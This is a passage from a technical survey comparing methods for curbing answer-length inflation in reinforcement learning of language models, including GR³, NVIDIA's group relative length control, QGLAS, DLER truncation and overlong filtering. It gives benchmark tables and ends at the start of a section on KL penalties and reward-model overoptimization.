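The condition does not detect the reversals in the four-answer example. At α = 0.33, the hypothetical answer would earn 0.80/1.33 = 0.60, which is above the mean of 0.58, so the group meets the condition even though all four real answers have the wrong sign. The answer that the condition protects has 250 tokens, while the answer with the highest reward has 400.

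### GR³ on chat

The chat experiments used the non-reasoning versions of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, with prompts from a public collection of human comparisons between chatbots. Training lasted 400 steps and used the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2. The benchmarks Arena-Hard-Auto and AlpacaEval both use a language model to judge answers, but only the AlpacaEval score corrects for length.

| Model and training | Arena-Hard-Auto | Tokens | AlpacaEval | Tokens |
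|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 66.6 | 1,139 | 40.1 | 737 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 85.8 | 2,374 | 33.9 | 1,993 |
| Qwen3-4B, GR³ | 85.9 | 1,377 | 44.1 | 859 |
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 77.2 | 1,171 | 50.2 | 778 |
| Qwen3-8B, GRPO | 90.6 | 2,343 | 53.5 | 1,670 |
| Qwen3-8B, GR³ | 92.8 | 1,178 | 55.8 | 765 |

GR³ matched or beat plain GRPO on both benchmarks with far shorter answers. The Arena-Hard-Auto result is strong evidence because a judge that favours long answers would have helped GRPO there. Qwen3-4B's length-corrected AlpacaEval score was lower after plain GRPO than before training, which suggests that part of GRPO's gain on Arena-Hard-Auto came from length.

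In these runs α was only 0.00133, compared with 0.33 for mathematics and code. In the four-answer example, this value doesn't reverse any signs and changes the ratio between the longest and shortest answers' rewards by less than 0.2%. Surprisingly, such a weak penalty still halved the length of Qwen3-8B's answers.

The sigmoid probably explains this. As the policy improves, its answers may all score well above the fixed reference, where the sigmoid is almost flat. Answers that beat the reference by 5 and 6 points get rewards of 0.9933 and 0.9975, a gap of 0.0042. The length penalty creates a gap of about 0.0013 between an answer half the average length and one 1.5 times the average. For answers 8 and 9 points above the reference, the gap in quality reward is only 0.0002, so the penalty outweighs it. If so, length had little influence early in training and much more later, when the policy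 already wrote good answers. This fits the answer lengths under GR³, which first rose and then fell.

### NVIDIA's group relative length control

NVIDIA also compares lengths within a group, but uses an additive term. For Nemotron 3 Nano, the reward model compared each of the 16 answers to a prompt with the next one, in a circle, and the average of an answer's grades became its base reward. To this the company added a length term for the reasoning and another for the final answer. Each starts from a weight

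w = 1 − (length − shortest) / (longest − shortest),

which is 1 for the shortest in the group and 0 for the longest. Subtracting the group's average weight makes the adjustments sum to zero, and NVIDIA multiplied the result by 0.5. The answer with the shortest reasoning got another 0.5 points if its base reward reached the group's 80th percentile, and the same rule applied to the shortest final answer.

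An answer that is shortest in both parts therefore gains 1 point over one that is longest in both, or 2 points if it also earns both bonuses, which are the only length terms that depend on quality. The grades run from 1 to 5, so the length terms can outweigh clear differences in quality.

Comparing answers within a group protects prompts that need long answers, because an answer only has to be short compared with others in its group. But the difference in penalty between the shortest and longest answers is always the same, however little their lengths differ. If the reasoning in one group runs from 1,000 to 1,010 tokens, those ten extra tokens add as much penalty as 1,000 might on another prompt. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* criticises a method that divides by the standard deviation of length for a similar reason. On easy maths problems, where lengths hardly differ, that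 method penalised tiny differences severely, and the model learned to leave out necessary steps. GR³ avoids this by dividing by the average length.

NVIDIA reports that verbosity fell by 30% during training without a loss of accuracy. It reports no comparison run without the length control, so it is hard to judge how much the control harmed training, if at all. Most of the growth in length had been in reasoning that chat prompts seldom need, which made it easier to cut text without losing quality.

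NVIDIA was still using the method in November 2026. For Nemotron 3.5 Bolt, it increased the penalties on reasoning and final answers when they grew longer. It also stopped masking cut-off answers in the tasks with verifiable rewards. Alternately tightening and loosening these controls during training improved accuracy and kept answers shorter, which suggests that no fixed setting was right for the whole run.

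### How often signs reverse

Weng and colleagues explain why a reversal can affect an answer that receives no adjustment. Bonuses for other answers raise the group's mean reward by the average bonus. If an answer without a bonus started above the mean by less than this amount, its advantage turns negative. The 400-token answer in the example started 0.04 above the mean and the average bonus was 0.075, so it ended 0.035 below the new mean.

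To measure how often this happens, they applied GR³ with α = 0.3 to stored groups of answers from training runs and counted an advantage as reversed if its sign flipped. They then repeated the calculation with the same rewards converted to 0s and 1s in four ways, giving a 1 to answers above the group's mean or to the top 25%, 50% or 75%, and averaged the results.

| Source of the reward | Reversed with graded rewards | Reversed with 0/1 rewards |
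|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 5.08% | 0.10% |
| Language model judging against a checklist | 18.56% | 0.15% |
| Language model giving an overall score | 11.54% | 0.66% |
| Average | 11.73% | 0.30% |

Both columns use the same answers and lengths, so they differ only because of the form of the reward. With 0/1 rewards, the gap between success and failure is too large for the length penalty to outweigh in most groups. If half the answers succeed and α is 0.3, a successful answer would have to be more than five times the average length to get a negative advantage.

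The figure of 0.30% probably understates the problem in real training with verifiable rewards. GR³'s analysis predicts reversals in groups where nearly all the answers are successes. A model training on easy problems may get 15 out of 16 answers right, but at most about 75% of the answers in a converted group count as successes.

Dividing by the group's standard deviation cannot reverse an advantage's sign, but it can greatly enlarge an advantage that the length penalty has already reversed. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), on models that recommend items, compares 0/1 rewards with rewards equal to the share of 40 people who named an item. With eight answers and 0/1 rewards, the effect of the division stays within a factor of 1.51 of a constant. With the share as the reward, one person's vote can produce as large an advantage as all 40 votes. A length penalty added to nearly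 equal rewards can therefore produce a full-sized update.

### Normalising before adding length

GR³ and NVIDIA's method both include length in the reward before computing the advantage. *LEAD* (2026) also identifies this order as a source of problems when a correctness reward and a length reward are added together. One alternative is to normalise each reward separately.

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows that adding rewards before computing advantages can erase differences between answers. If one answer fails two checks and another passes only one of them, GRPO gives the pair the same advantages as if the second had passed both. GDPO instead computes an advantage for each reward within the group and then adds the advantages, so passing both checks counts twice as much as passing one. In the four-answer example, a weight of 0.2 on the length advantage would give +1.00, +0.54,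 −0.54 and −1.00, with no reversals. At equal weights, however, the quality and length advantages would almost cancel.

Separate normalisation makes the weight easier to interpret, but Liu and colleagues found that when one goal is much easier than the other, the model often concentrates on the easy goal whatever its weight. Their remedy is to give the easier reward only if the harder one reaches a threshold. Length is an easy goal, but a threshold works best with a clear standard of success, which a reward model's scores do not provide.

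Another option is to compute the advantage from quality alone and account for length only afterwards. *Learning When to Think* (2026) describes one method for shortening reasoning that multiplies the reward by a discount for each token before normalisation. Another, GRPO-λ, applies its discount after normalisation, so the group's outcome still determines the sign of each update.

### QGLAS

The method of Weng and colleagues, quality-gated length advantage shaping (QGLAS), applies this order to graded rewards. It computes advantages from the quality reward, then adds a bonus:

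new advantage = A + λ · h.

The factor h is above zero only for favoured answers (those with a positive advantage) that are shorter than the average favoured answer. It rises in proportion to how much shorter they are and reaches its maximum of 1 at half that average length. All other advantages are unchanged. Because the bonus is never negative and applies only to positive advantages, it cannot change an advantage's sign.

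The strength λ is set separately for each group. It increases with the spread of rewards across the whole group, which keeps the bonus in proportion to the advantages. It decreases when the favoured answers differ clearly in quality, so length matters most when those answers are about equally good.

In the example, the favoured answers have 400 and 300 tokens, an average of 350. The 300-token answer is 14% shorter than average, so h is about 0.29. With the paper's main settings, λ is about 1.04 and the bonus is 0.30. The table compares the resulting advantages with those of the other methods. For NVIDIA's method, the table uses the coefficient of 0.2 from Weng and colleagues' main comparison and treats the whole text as the final answer.

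| Length (tokens) | Quality only | Additive bonus | GR³, α = 0.33 | Group relative length control | QGLAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | +1.26 | −1.40 | −1.28 | −1.38 | +1.26 |
| 300 | +0.63 | −0.20 | −0.42 | −0.31 | +0.93 |
| 200 | −0.63 | +0.20 | +0.23 | +0.31 | −0.63 |
| 100 | −1.26 | +1.40 | +1.46 | +1.38 | −1.26 |

Only QGLAS keeps the signs, but it does not shorten answers on this prompt. Both favoured answers are longer than the group's average of 250 tokens, so the update still pushes the policy towards longer text. QGLAS can shorten answers only when some of the better ones are also fairly short.

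If the reward rises with length because longer answers are better, QGLAS gives the right result. If it rises because the reward model is biased, QGLAS preserves the bias, and the other methods may be right to reverse the signs. Weng and colleagues accept this limit. They assume training on the quality reward alone is worth imitating and treat a faulty reward as a separate problem, so their method complements a repaired reward model rather than replacing one.

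### The comparison at equal length

Weng and colleagues compared the methods on Qwen3-4B and GLM-4.7-Flash, using 13,000 open-ended prompts on instruction following, writing and decisions. They varied the strength of each method and selected policies whose answers were about 30% shorter than those of the policy trained for quality alone. The score below averages three benchmarks: IFBench, which tests precise instruction following, and the hard prompts and creative writing tasks of Arena-Hard-v2. The gain kept is each policy's improvement over the starting model, as a percentage of the improvement from training for quality alone.

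| Training | Qwen3-4B: score | Tokens | Gain kept | GLM-4.7-Flash: score | Tokens | Gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.5 | 3,792 | 0% | 43.0 | 6,571 | 0% |
| Quality only | 32.0 | 4,207 | 100% | 60.3 | 7,199 | 100% |
| GR³ | 29.2 | 2,824 | 75.5% | 55.1 | 4,780 | 70.2% |
| Group relative length control | 29.1 | 2,877 | 74.9% | 54.8 | 4,935 | 68.3% |
| QGLAS | 32.3 | 2,845 | 102.0% | 60.0 | 4,904 | 98.4% |

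QGLAS kept essentially the whole gain, while the other two methods lost between a quarter and a third of it. The Qwen figures are averages of three training runs, and QGLAS scored at least 2 points higher than both other methods in each run. GLM had only one run per method. GPT-4.1 also compared the Qwen policies' answers and preferred those from QGLAS on hard prompts and creative writing in every run. The methods' answers were about equally long, so a judge's preference for long answers cannot explain this result.

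The results behind the averages differ between benchmarks. About 90% of Qwen's improvement from training for quality alone came from creative writing, where its score rose from 16.5 to 48.2. QGLAS raised that score further, to 50.5, but scored slightly lower than training for quality alone on the other two benchmarks. On hard prompts, QGLAS scored 20.4, group relative length control 20.1 and GR³ 17.1. GR³ and group relative length control both did much worse than QGLAS on hard prompts with GLM, but only slightly worse on creative writing. QGLAS therefore leads consistently, but the kind of task on which the other methods fall furthest behind varies between models.

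Stronger settings reduced quality under every method. The next table shows how much shorter Qwen's answers were than after training for quality alone, and how much of the gain remained.

| Method | Weakest setting | Setting in the main comparison | Strongest setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| QGLAS | 14% shorter, 111% kept | 32% shorter, 102% kept | 46% shorter, 74% kept |
| GR³ | 17% shorter, 94% kept | 33% shorter, 76% kept | 49% shorter, 45% kept |
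| Group relative length control | 16% shorter, 94% kept | 32% shorter, 75% kept | 47% shorter, 54% kept |

Preserving the signs delays the point at which shortening answers starts to hurt performance, but does not remove it. With QGLAS, Qwen's answers could become about a third shorter before any of the average gain disappeared.

### How much of the loss comes from reversed signs

QGLAS differs from the other methods in several ways, so its better result does not prove that reversed signs caused their losses. Weng and colleagues therefore repeated GR³ training with Qwen3-4B and tried three ways of correcting only the reversed advantages. They also removed individual parts of QGLAS. All the policies below wrote answers about 30% to 33% shorter than those of a policy trained for quality alone.

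| Method | Gain kept |
|---|---|
| GR³ | 75.5% |
| GR³, reversed advantages replaced by their original values | 80.0% |
| GR³, reversed advantages given their original sign but the new size | 83.6% |
| GR³, reversed advantages set to zero | 86.8% |
| QGLAS with a fixed strength | 82.0% |
| QGLAS with length added to the reward before computing advantages | 87.9% |
| QGLAS | 102.0% |

Every correction helped, which supports the claim that reversals do harm. But the best one closed only 43% of the gap between GR³ and QGLAS. The smallest improvement, 4.5 percentage points, is about as large as the variation between GR³ runs, and each correction was tested in only one run.

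Restoring the original advantages worked worst of the corrections, and ignoring the contested answers worked better. This is also unexpected, because restoring the advantages should work best if wrong signs were the main problem. Advantages small enough for length to reverse may also contain little information about quality, in which case training loses little by leaving those answers out.

The fixed-strength version of QGLAS is the clearest evidence that signs are not the whole explanation. It reversed no signs but still lost 18% of the gain, whereas the full method lost none. How strongly length counts on each prompt therefore seems to matter at least as much as preserving the signs. The full method reorders some favoured answers, but mostly those nearly equal in quality. With the reward model, it reordered 12.3% of the closest fifth of pairs and none of the most widely separated fifth.

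The rate of 11.73% is also too high for the runs in which Weng and colleagues measured a loss. They trained GR³ only with the reward model, for which the rate was 5.08%. With the other two sources, where reversals were more common, they trained QGLAS and a quality-only policy. QGLAS kept 99.4% of the gain in both cases with answers 28% to 29% shorter, so it works with those rewards, but they did not measure how much GR³ would have lost.

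### Two different results for GR³

*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* describes GR³ as lossless, while Weng and colleagues found that it lost a quarter or more of the gain. By the same measure, GR³ in the original paper's chat experiments kept 116% of plain GRPO's gain on Arena-Hard-Auto with Qwen3-8B, with answers 50% shorter than GRPO's, and about 101% with Qwen3-4B, with answers 42% shorter. The two papers' experiments used the same reward model but differed in most other respects.

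| | *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* | Weng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, without reasoning | Qwen3-4B and GLM-4.7-Flash, with reasoning |
| Prompts | Human comparisons of chatbots | Instructions, writing and decisions |
| Benchmarks | Arena-Hard-Auto, AlpacaEval | IFBench, Arena-Hard-v2 |
| Optimiser | GRPO, divides by the standard deviation | GSPO, without that division |
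| Training | 400 steps, 8 answers per prompt | 1,000 steps, 16 answers per prompt |
| Sigmoid compares an answer with | A reference answer | The group's median answer |
| α | 0.00133 | 0.3 in the main comparison, 0.1 to 0.6 overall |
| Growth without length control | 100% to 108% on Arena-Hard-Auto | 10% to 11% |

GSPO is a relative of GRPO that limits updates for whole answers instead of single tokens.

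The last row may matter most. In the original experiments, plain GRPO doubled the length of the answers, so GR³ could halve them without making them shorter than the starting model's. In the later comparison, training lengthened the output by only about a tenth. Making it 30% shorter took it well below the starting length, where there is less padding to remove. When Weng and colleagues used GR³ at its weakest setting, Qwen's output was 8% shorter than before training and kept 94% of the gain. GR³ therefore looks much better at preventing growth than at compressing answers below their original length.

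The choice of reference also helps explain the difference in α. Weng and colleagues followed GR³'s own calibration rule, and every value up to 0.6 satisfied it in at least 99.9% of groups. Because they compared each answer with the group's median, their rewards centred on 0.5, where the sigmoid is steep and the best answer stands well above the mean. With a fixed reference, the best reward may exceed the mean by very little, so even a small α can break the rule. Following the rule thus led to penalties hundreds of times stronger in one set-up than in the other. In the comparison, some settings that satisfied the rule lost more than half of the gain, so meeting it does not guarantee that training will preserve quality.

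### Whether this applies to PPO

All these results come from methods that compare several answers to one prompt. The failures that Singhal and colleagues reported in 2023 came from PPO, which compares an answer with a value network's estimate. The sign of an answer's advantage can reverse in PPO too, because once the value network has learned to include the length bonus, its estimate rises by the average bonus, just as the group's mean does. In the four-answer example, an accurate network would predict 0.76 at the first token without the bonus and 0.835 with it, and the 400-token answer would again change from better than expected to worse.

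The length penalty could affect later tokens differently, because the value network updates its estimate as the answer grows. After 350 tokens it can predict that the bonus will be close to zero, so length has little effect on the advantages of the remaining tokens. The penalty falls mainly on earlier tokens, before the network could predict a long answer. PPO might therefore reverse the sign of the advantage for some tokens in an answer and not others.

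Weng and colleagues did not train with a value network, and QGLAS would need changes to work with PPO. With only one answer per prompt, there is no set of favoured answers from which to calculate a target length or the spread in quality. Tokens in the same answer can also have advantages of different signs, so it is unclear which should get the bonus.

Sign reversal could still help explain why length penalties failed on WebGPT and Stack. With N = 100, Singhal and colleagues' formula lowered an answer's reward by 1.3 standard deviations for 130 extra tokens. If rewards follow a bell curve, two randomly chosen answers differ by about 1.1 standard deviations on average, so the penalty was large enough to reverse many ordinary differences in reward. But their WebGPT reward model's scores correlated with length at 0.72, and some of those differences reflected only length. Reversing them would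 have corrected the reward, and the published results do not separate these reversals from the harmful ones.

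## Cutting off long outputs without losing the learning signal

Truncation gives zero reward to any answer that runs past the limit and leaves all other rewards unchanged, so it needs no formula for weighing length against quality. However, accuracy often falls. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *DLER* (short for "Doing Length Penalty Right", and also the name of their training recipe), attribute this to the training algorithm used with the limit and argue that a few changes to the algorithm restore the accuracy. Almost all the evidence on this claim comes from mathematics and code with verifiable rewards, and only some of it carries over to a learned reward model.

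### How a tight limit disturbs GRPO

Liu and colleagues started from DeepSeek-R1-7B, an open reasoning model whose answers to AIME problems average about 13,000 tokens. They trained it on 40,000 competition problems, with 16 answers to each. Correct answers that finished within 4,000 tokens earned a reward of 1, and all others earned 0.

Early in training, all 16 answers scored zero on nearly half the prompts, mainly because they all ran over the length limit. The policy learned nothing from these prompts, because every advantage is zero when all the rewards in a group are equal. Later in training, it learned nothing from nearly 40% of prompts because all 16 answers were correct.

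Tighter limits also raised the variance of the advantages. Before training, the average variance per prompt was 0.29 with a limit of 16,000 tokens, 0.30 at 12,000, 0.32 at 8,000 and 0.40 at 4,000. Liu and colleagues conclude that truncation makes GRPO's advantages noisier and more biased, but the increase may only reflect a larger share of prompts with both successes and failures. The variance of rewards that are all 0 or 1 cannot exceed 0.25, so the figures probably describe advantages after GRPO has divided by the group's standard deviation. That division gives every group with mixed results a variance of 1, and groups with equal rewards have a variance of 0. An average of 0.40 would then mean that 40% of prompts had mixed results.

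Their mathematical argument for greater bias also relies on a false assumption, that the average of 1 divided by the standard deviation rises as the rewards spread out. That average falls, so the case for changing the normalisation rests on the training runs.

The third problem was a collapse in entropy, which measures how evenly the policy spreads probability over possible next tokens. A policy with very low entropy writes nearly the same answer every time and stops trying other approaches. Liu and colleagues suspect that PPO's clipping, which GRPO keeps, caused the collapse. The clipping affected only about 1% of tokens, but many of these were words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which often begin a new line of reasoning.

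### Three changes to the optimiser

The first change in the recipe is batch-wise normalisation, which subtracts each group's mean reward, as GRPO does, but divides by a single standard deviation for the whole batch. For example, if 1 of 16 answers to a hard problem is correct and 8 of 16 answers to an easier problem are correct, GRPO gives the correct answer to the hard problem an advantage of +3.9 and each correct answer to the easier one +1.0. If the batch contained only these two groups, batch-wise normalisation would give +2.4 and +1.3. A single answer that happened to finish within the length limit therefore has less influence on the update.

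With GRPO, accuracy on AIME 2024 kept falling as answers got shorter. With batch-wise normalisation, accuracy began to recover after about 100 steps and ended about 3 points higher than with GRPO at a similar answer length, though still below the starting model's.

Liu and colleagues then raised the upper clipping limit from 0.2 to 0.28 and left the lower one at 0.2. A token with a probability of 1% can then rise to about 1.28% in one round, instead of 1.2%, before its objective stops growing. Over ten rounds at these rates, it would reach about 12% instead of 6%. With the higher limit, entropy rose after an initial drop. This is a slightly surprising remedy for long answers, since the words whose probabilities can now rise faster tend to lengthen reasoning.

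The last change, dynamic sampling, discards prompts on which all 16 answers have the same reward and draws new ones until the batch is full. Without it, answers levelled off at about 2,000 tokens, half the limit, whereas adding it made them shorten quickly and then grow again to use the available space. Dynamic sampling can't extract a learning signal from a prompt on which every answer is too long, so such a prompt enters the update only once the policy has learned on easier problems to finish sooner.

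After 450 steps with all three changes, the average length of the 7B model's answers on five mathematics benchmarks fell 69%, from 7,747 tokens to 2,405. A 1.5B model's answers shortened by 77%. In Liu and colleagues' own tests, both models were at least as accurate as before on every benchmark.

### Whether the accuracy came back

Two other groups tested the released models and found that the larger one had lost accuracy. Their results appear in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, which introduced GR³, and *Anti-Length Shift* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a different truncation method. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

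| Benchmark and tester | Answers per problem | 7B: before | 7B: DLER | 1.5B: before | 1.5B: DLER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, Liu and colleagues | 16 | 55.4 | 55.6 | 29.8 | 34.4 |
| AIME 2024, *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* | 32 | 52.4 | 49.5 | 30.0 | 34.3 |
| AIME 2024, Wu and colleagues | 32 | 55.1 | 50.6 | 30.0 | 35.8 |
| AIME 2025, *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* | 32 | 39.4 | 35.6 | 23.6 | 27.8 |
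| AIME 2025, Wu and colleagues | 32 | 39.9 | 33.6 | 23.5 | 25.6 |

Sampling noise explains part of the disagreement. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025), a report on another 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, gives the standard deviation of an AIME 2024 average as 1.8 points with 16 answers per problem and 1.2 with 32. If the noise is similar here, the difference between two models has a standard deviation of about 2.5 points in Liu and colleagues' test and 1.7 in the others. Their gain of 0.2 points is therefore compatible with a real loss of 3 points. The 2.9-point loss in the GR³ paper would not be convincing on its own, but all four outside comparisons for the 7B model found a loss.

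The outside testers had competing methods to promote, and both groups include staff of the Chinese company Xiaohongshu, so they are not fully independent. But some of their results favour DLER. In both tests, the 1.5B model improved on every benchmark, and the 7B model improved slightly on the easier AMC and MATH-500 problems. DLER probably lowers the stronger 7B model's scores on hard problems by a few points.

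Liu and colleagues' own results show signs of the same drawback. With 16 attempts at each AIME problem, the starting 7B model solved 83.3% of the problems at least once, and the DLER model solved 75.2%. The DLER model needed 256 attempts to reach 83.3%. It generated them in 85 seconds, while the starting model took 221 seconds to generate its 16, because short answers run well in parallel. But at its average answer length, the DLER model would have written about four times as many tokens in total as the starting model.

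Liu and colleagues also applied part of the recipe to Nemotron-8B, a stronger model, with a looser limit of 6,000 tokens. Its AIME 2024 accuracy fell from 66.4% to 63.5%, which they attribute to public training problems that were too easy for the model. They recovered the lost accuracy by adding only the largest quarter of the weight changes, scaled by 0.7, to the original model. Answers were still 46% shorter.

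All these comparisons use the starting model as the baseline, but training without a tight limit would have improved that model. In the GR³ paper, GRPO with a limit of about 16,000 tokens raised the 7B model's accuracy on AIME 2024 to 57.1%, 7.6 points above the DLER model. For the 1.5B model, accuracy was 32.5% after 800 steps of training with plain truncation at 4,000 tokens, 34.3% with DLER, and 41.0% with GRPO at the looser limit. The runs differ in other respects, but the results suggest that a better optimiser recovered only a small part of the accuracy lost to the tight limit.

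The best evidence for Liu and colleagues' claim comes from changing the length penalty while keeping their DLER recipe. They tried truncation and three more elaborate penalties, and none was better in both accuracy and length. Models trained with DLER and the penalty from *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* were more accurate than the original released models, with outputs of similar or shorter length. The optimiser therefore matters, even if it cannot remove every drawback of a tight limit.

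### When "too long" looks like "wrong"

Giving cut-off answers a score of zero treats those that were heading for the correct result the same as those that were making no progress. The formula in the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* shows that the policy can raise its expected reward by finishing more often or by being right more often when it finishes.

Truncation penalises sound reasoning more often when the length limit is low. Liu and colleagues counted the steps in the starting 7B model's AIME answers and found an average of 245 in correct answers and 736 in wrong ones. At about 34 tokens per step, those averages are roughly 8,300 and 25,000 tokens. A limit of 4,000 tokens therefore gives zero reward to many answers that would have been correct. With a limit of 32,000, most of the answers cut off would probably have been wrong.

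This difference may explain why masking truncated answers, which many papers call overlong filtering, helps at some limits and hurts at others. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* trained in four stages with rising limits and compared masking with a negative reward in each. Masking clearly helped at 8,000 tokens, where the limit initially cut off about 30% of answers. The benefit was smaller at 16,000 and had almost disappeared at 24,000. At 32,000, masking scored lower than the negative reward, with 70.2% against 71.4% on AIME 2024 and 45.1% against 48.0% on a set of coding problems. It still scored lower when the test allowed 64,000 tokens. *Part I* (2025), which compares common techniques for training reasoning models, also reports a substantial benefit at 8,000 tokens, while at 20,000 masking tended to produce longer answers.

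Skywork found no such benefit from masking cut-off answers at a training limit of 8,000 tokens. Masking before computing the group's mean made finished answers more accurate during training, but all three versions were equally accurate when tested with a limit of 32,000 tokens. The report suggests that masking left too few answers in each update. Without a mask, the average AIME answer shrank from about 12,500 tokens to 5,400 at comparable accuracy, and later stages with looser limits raised both length and accuracy.

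Skywork used the same 7B starting model as Liu and colleagues, with twice the length limit. It also discarded groups of answers that all earned the same reward and kept entropy from falling too low, so its success fits the view that the optimiser matters. The two reports on 8,000-token limits still disagree about masking, perhaps because *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* started from a stronger model.

One compromise is to mask only some of the cut answers. *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* masks a cut answer with a set probability, provided the answer is not already wrong and its ending does not repeat itself. In the paper's coding experiments, masking every cut answer made scores rise quickly and then fall. Selective masking was more stable and ended with higher scores than masking all of them or none.

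Even a limit that affects few answers creates some pressure to be brief. In *PAEC* (2026), a limit of 3,072 tokens cut off about a tenth of answers at the start of training, and the policy gradually learned to stay within it. Leaving long answers out of training removes that pressure. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) generated 16 answers per prompt and trained only on the 8 shortest. With both models they tried, answers grew longer than without this method, although they had expected the shorter answers that earlier work reported. They suspect that the policy needs to be penalised for long failures, which can't happen if those answers are left out.

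Wu and colleagues avoid confusing length with error by cutting only correct answers. Their method, dynamic outlier truncation, lets the policy finish all its answers to a prompt. If every answer is correct, it cuts those more than three standard deviations longer than the group's average. A cut answer loses its final result and scores zero, and because the full answer was correct, the zero penalises only its length. If the method cuts one of 32 answers, that answer gets an advantage of about −5.6 and each of the others gets about +0.18. The method does not affect hard problems, on which some answers fail.

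They also trained their models under an ordinary limit. On AIME 2024, the 7B model scored 55.1% before training, 54.8% after training with a 4,000-token limit, and 62.6% with an 8,000-token limit. A 32B model started at 72.4% and scored 65.3% with the 4,000-token limit and 73.2% with the 8,000-token limit. At 4,000 tokens, the 7B model did better than DLER's 50.6%, which is further evidence that the training method matters. But with the method unchanged, raising the limit from 4,000 to 8,000 tokens improved scores by about 8 points at both sizes.

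### Alternating tight and loose limits

If a tight limit teaches the policy to finish and a loose one lets it explore, training can use one after the other. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* reports that a stage limited to 8,000 tokens lowered accuracy on AIME 2025 from 48.4% to 44.6% and shortened answers from more than 5,000 tokens to about 4,000. The next stage, at 16,000 tokens, raised accuracy to 56.7%, compared with 51.8% when training started directly at 16,000. A temporary loss of accuracy under a tight limit is therefore a poor reason to abandon it. Training longer at 8,000 tokens did not help, as runs of 1,200, 1,600 and 2,300 steps led to similar results in the next stage.

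NVIDIA repeated the cycle during the training of Nemotron 3.5 Bolt. It tightened and loosened the group-relative length penalties and switched overlong filtering off and on, with limits of 4,096 tokens for answers with reasoning and 1,024 for those without. The reported benefit of alternating was higher accuracy, since tight settings had already controlled verbosity.

The finished model wrote fewer tokens on average than the model it started from and scored higher on most of 21 benchmarks. On a test of long conversations, the score rose from 42.1 to 53.1. NVIDIA gives no results for a run with constant settings, so it is unknown how much the cycle contributed. The training data and reward could account for much of the improvement.

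### The length at which accuracy peaks

A limit can also raise accuracy by stopping answers from becoming too long. Nohara and colleagues trained three small models with several length controls, each at a range of strengths, and kept the rest of the set-up the same. In most cases accuracy rose with average length up to a point, then levelled off or fell. On AIME 2024, the best version of Qwen3-4B-Base scored 24.7% with answers of about 6,600 tokens. The same model trained without a length penalty scored 19.5% with answers of more than 12,000 tokens.

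Nohara and colleagues looked for the cause by sampling many answers to each problem and recording the most common result. That result was correct more often as answers grew longer, even where average accuracy was falling. Average accuracy fell because individual answers became more scattered. Suppose 60 of 100 medium-length answers to a problem agree on the correct result, but only 50 of 100 longer ones do, with the rest spread over many different errors. The most common result is still correct, but average accuracy has dropped by 10 percentage points.

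Accuracy still declined at great length when Nohara and colleagues doubled the test limit to 64,000 tokens, so truncation in the test was not the cause. Less computation did not explain the lower accuracy at short lengths, which remained when all runs had the same training time. Accuracy did not always peak at an intermediate length. On AIME 2025, the hardest benchmark, the accuracy of the two Qwen models rose over almost the whole range of lengths. On the other benchmarks, Qwen3-1.7B trained without a penalty matched or slightly beat the best penalised version.

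The best length therefore depends on the model, the difficulty of the problem and how people use the answers. Someone who takes a majority vote over many samples can benefit from longer reasoning than someone who reads a single answer. The results in the GR³ paper are consistent with this. On AIME 2024, the 7B model scored 49.5% with DLER at about 3,300 tokens, 60.1% with GR³ at 7,900 and 57.1% with GRPO at 11,100.

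### What carries over to learned rewards

Two of DLER's three changes, batch-wise normalisation and the higher clipping limit, should work with a reward model. Batch-wise normalisation may be more useful there, because answers to one prompt often have nearly equal scores, and GRPO magnifies the small differences when it divides by their standard deviation. The higher clipping limit does not depend on the source of the reward. The third change, dynamic sampling, would rarely remove a prompt, since graded scores almost never tie exactly, but it would still remove prompts on which every answer was cut off and received the same fixed score.

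That fixed score needs more care than it does with verifiable rewards. If a share P of answers finish with an average score m, and cut answers receive f, the expected reward is

P · m + (1 − P) · f.

If m is 1 and P is 90%, raising P to 95% adds 0.10 points when f is −1 and 0.55 points when f is −10. To gain as much without finishing more often, the policy would have to improve its finished answers by 0.11 points in the first case and 0.61 in the second. With a very low failing score, the policy can therefore gain more by finishing on time more often than by substantially improving its answers.

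Dynamic outlier truncation is harder to transfer to RLHF because it requires groups in which every answer is correct, and a reward model does not label answers as correct. An engineer could apply it to groups in which every score exceeds a threshold, but would then rely on the reward model to recognise when an answer needs no more detail. The peak in accuracy may also be absent in chat, where there may be no single correct result for answers to agree on.

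Correctness checks and reward models that favour length differ most in how they score answers below the limit. A correctness check gives short and long correct solutions the same score, so a policy that has learned to finish gains nothing by filling the remaining space. A reward model that favours length rewards every extra sentence up to the limit. In the 2023 experiments with omission, two of three runs did not converge, and in the third the average answer length settled just above the threshold.

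## Does a KL penalty protect quality or only restrain training?

A KL penalty is meant to protect answer quality as well as limit length. It keeps the policy close to the SFT model, so answers should stay similar to those the reward model learned from, where its scores are most reliable. If this works, a policy trained with the penalty should write better answers than an unpenalised policy that has moved equally far from the SFT model. The opposing view is that the penalty only restrains training, so engineers could get the same answers by ending an unpenalised run sooner. A higher β would then shorten answers only by giving up part of the training.

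### The true-reward frontier

The second view goes back to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Human judgements are too expensive to collect throughout many training runs, so Gao and colleagues replaced the raters with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and used most of these labels to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then trained a policy with PPO to optimise a proxy's score, and used the gold model to measure how good the answers really were.

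The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed

gold score = d(a − b · ln d),

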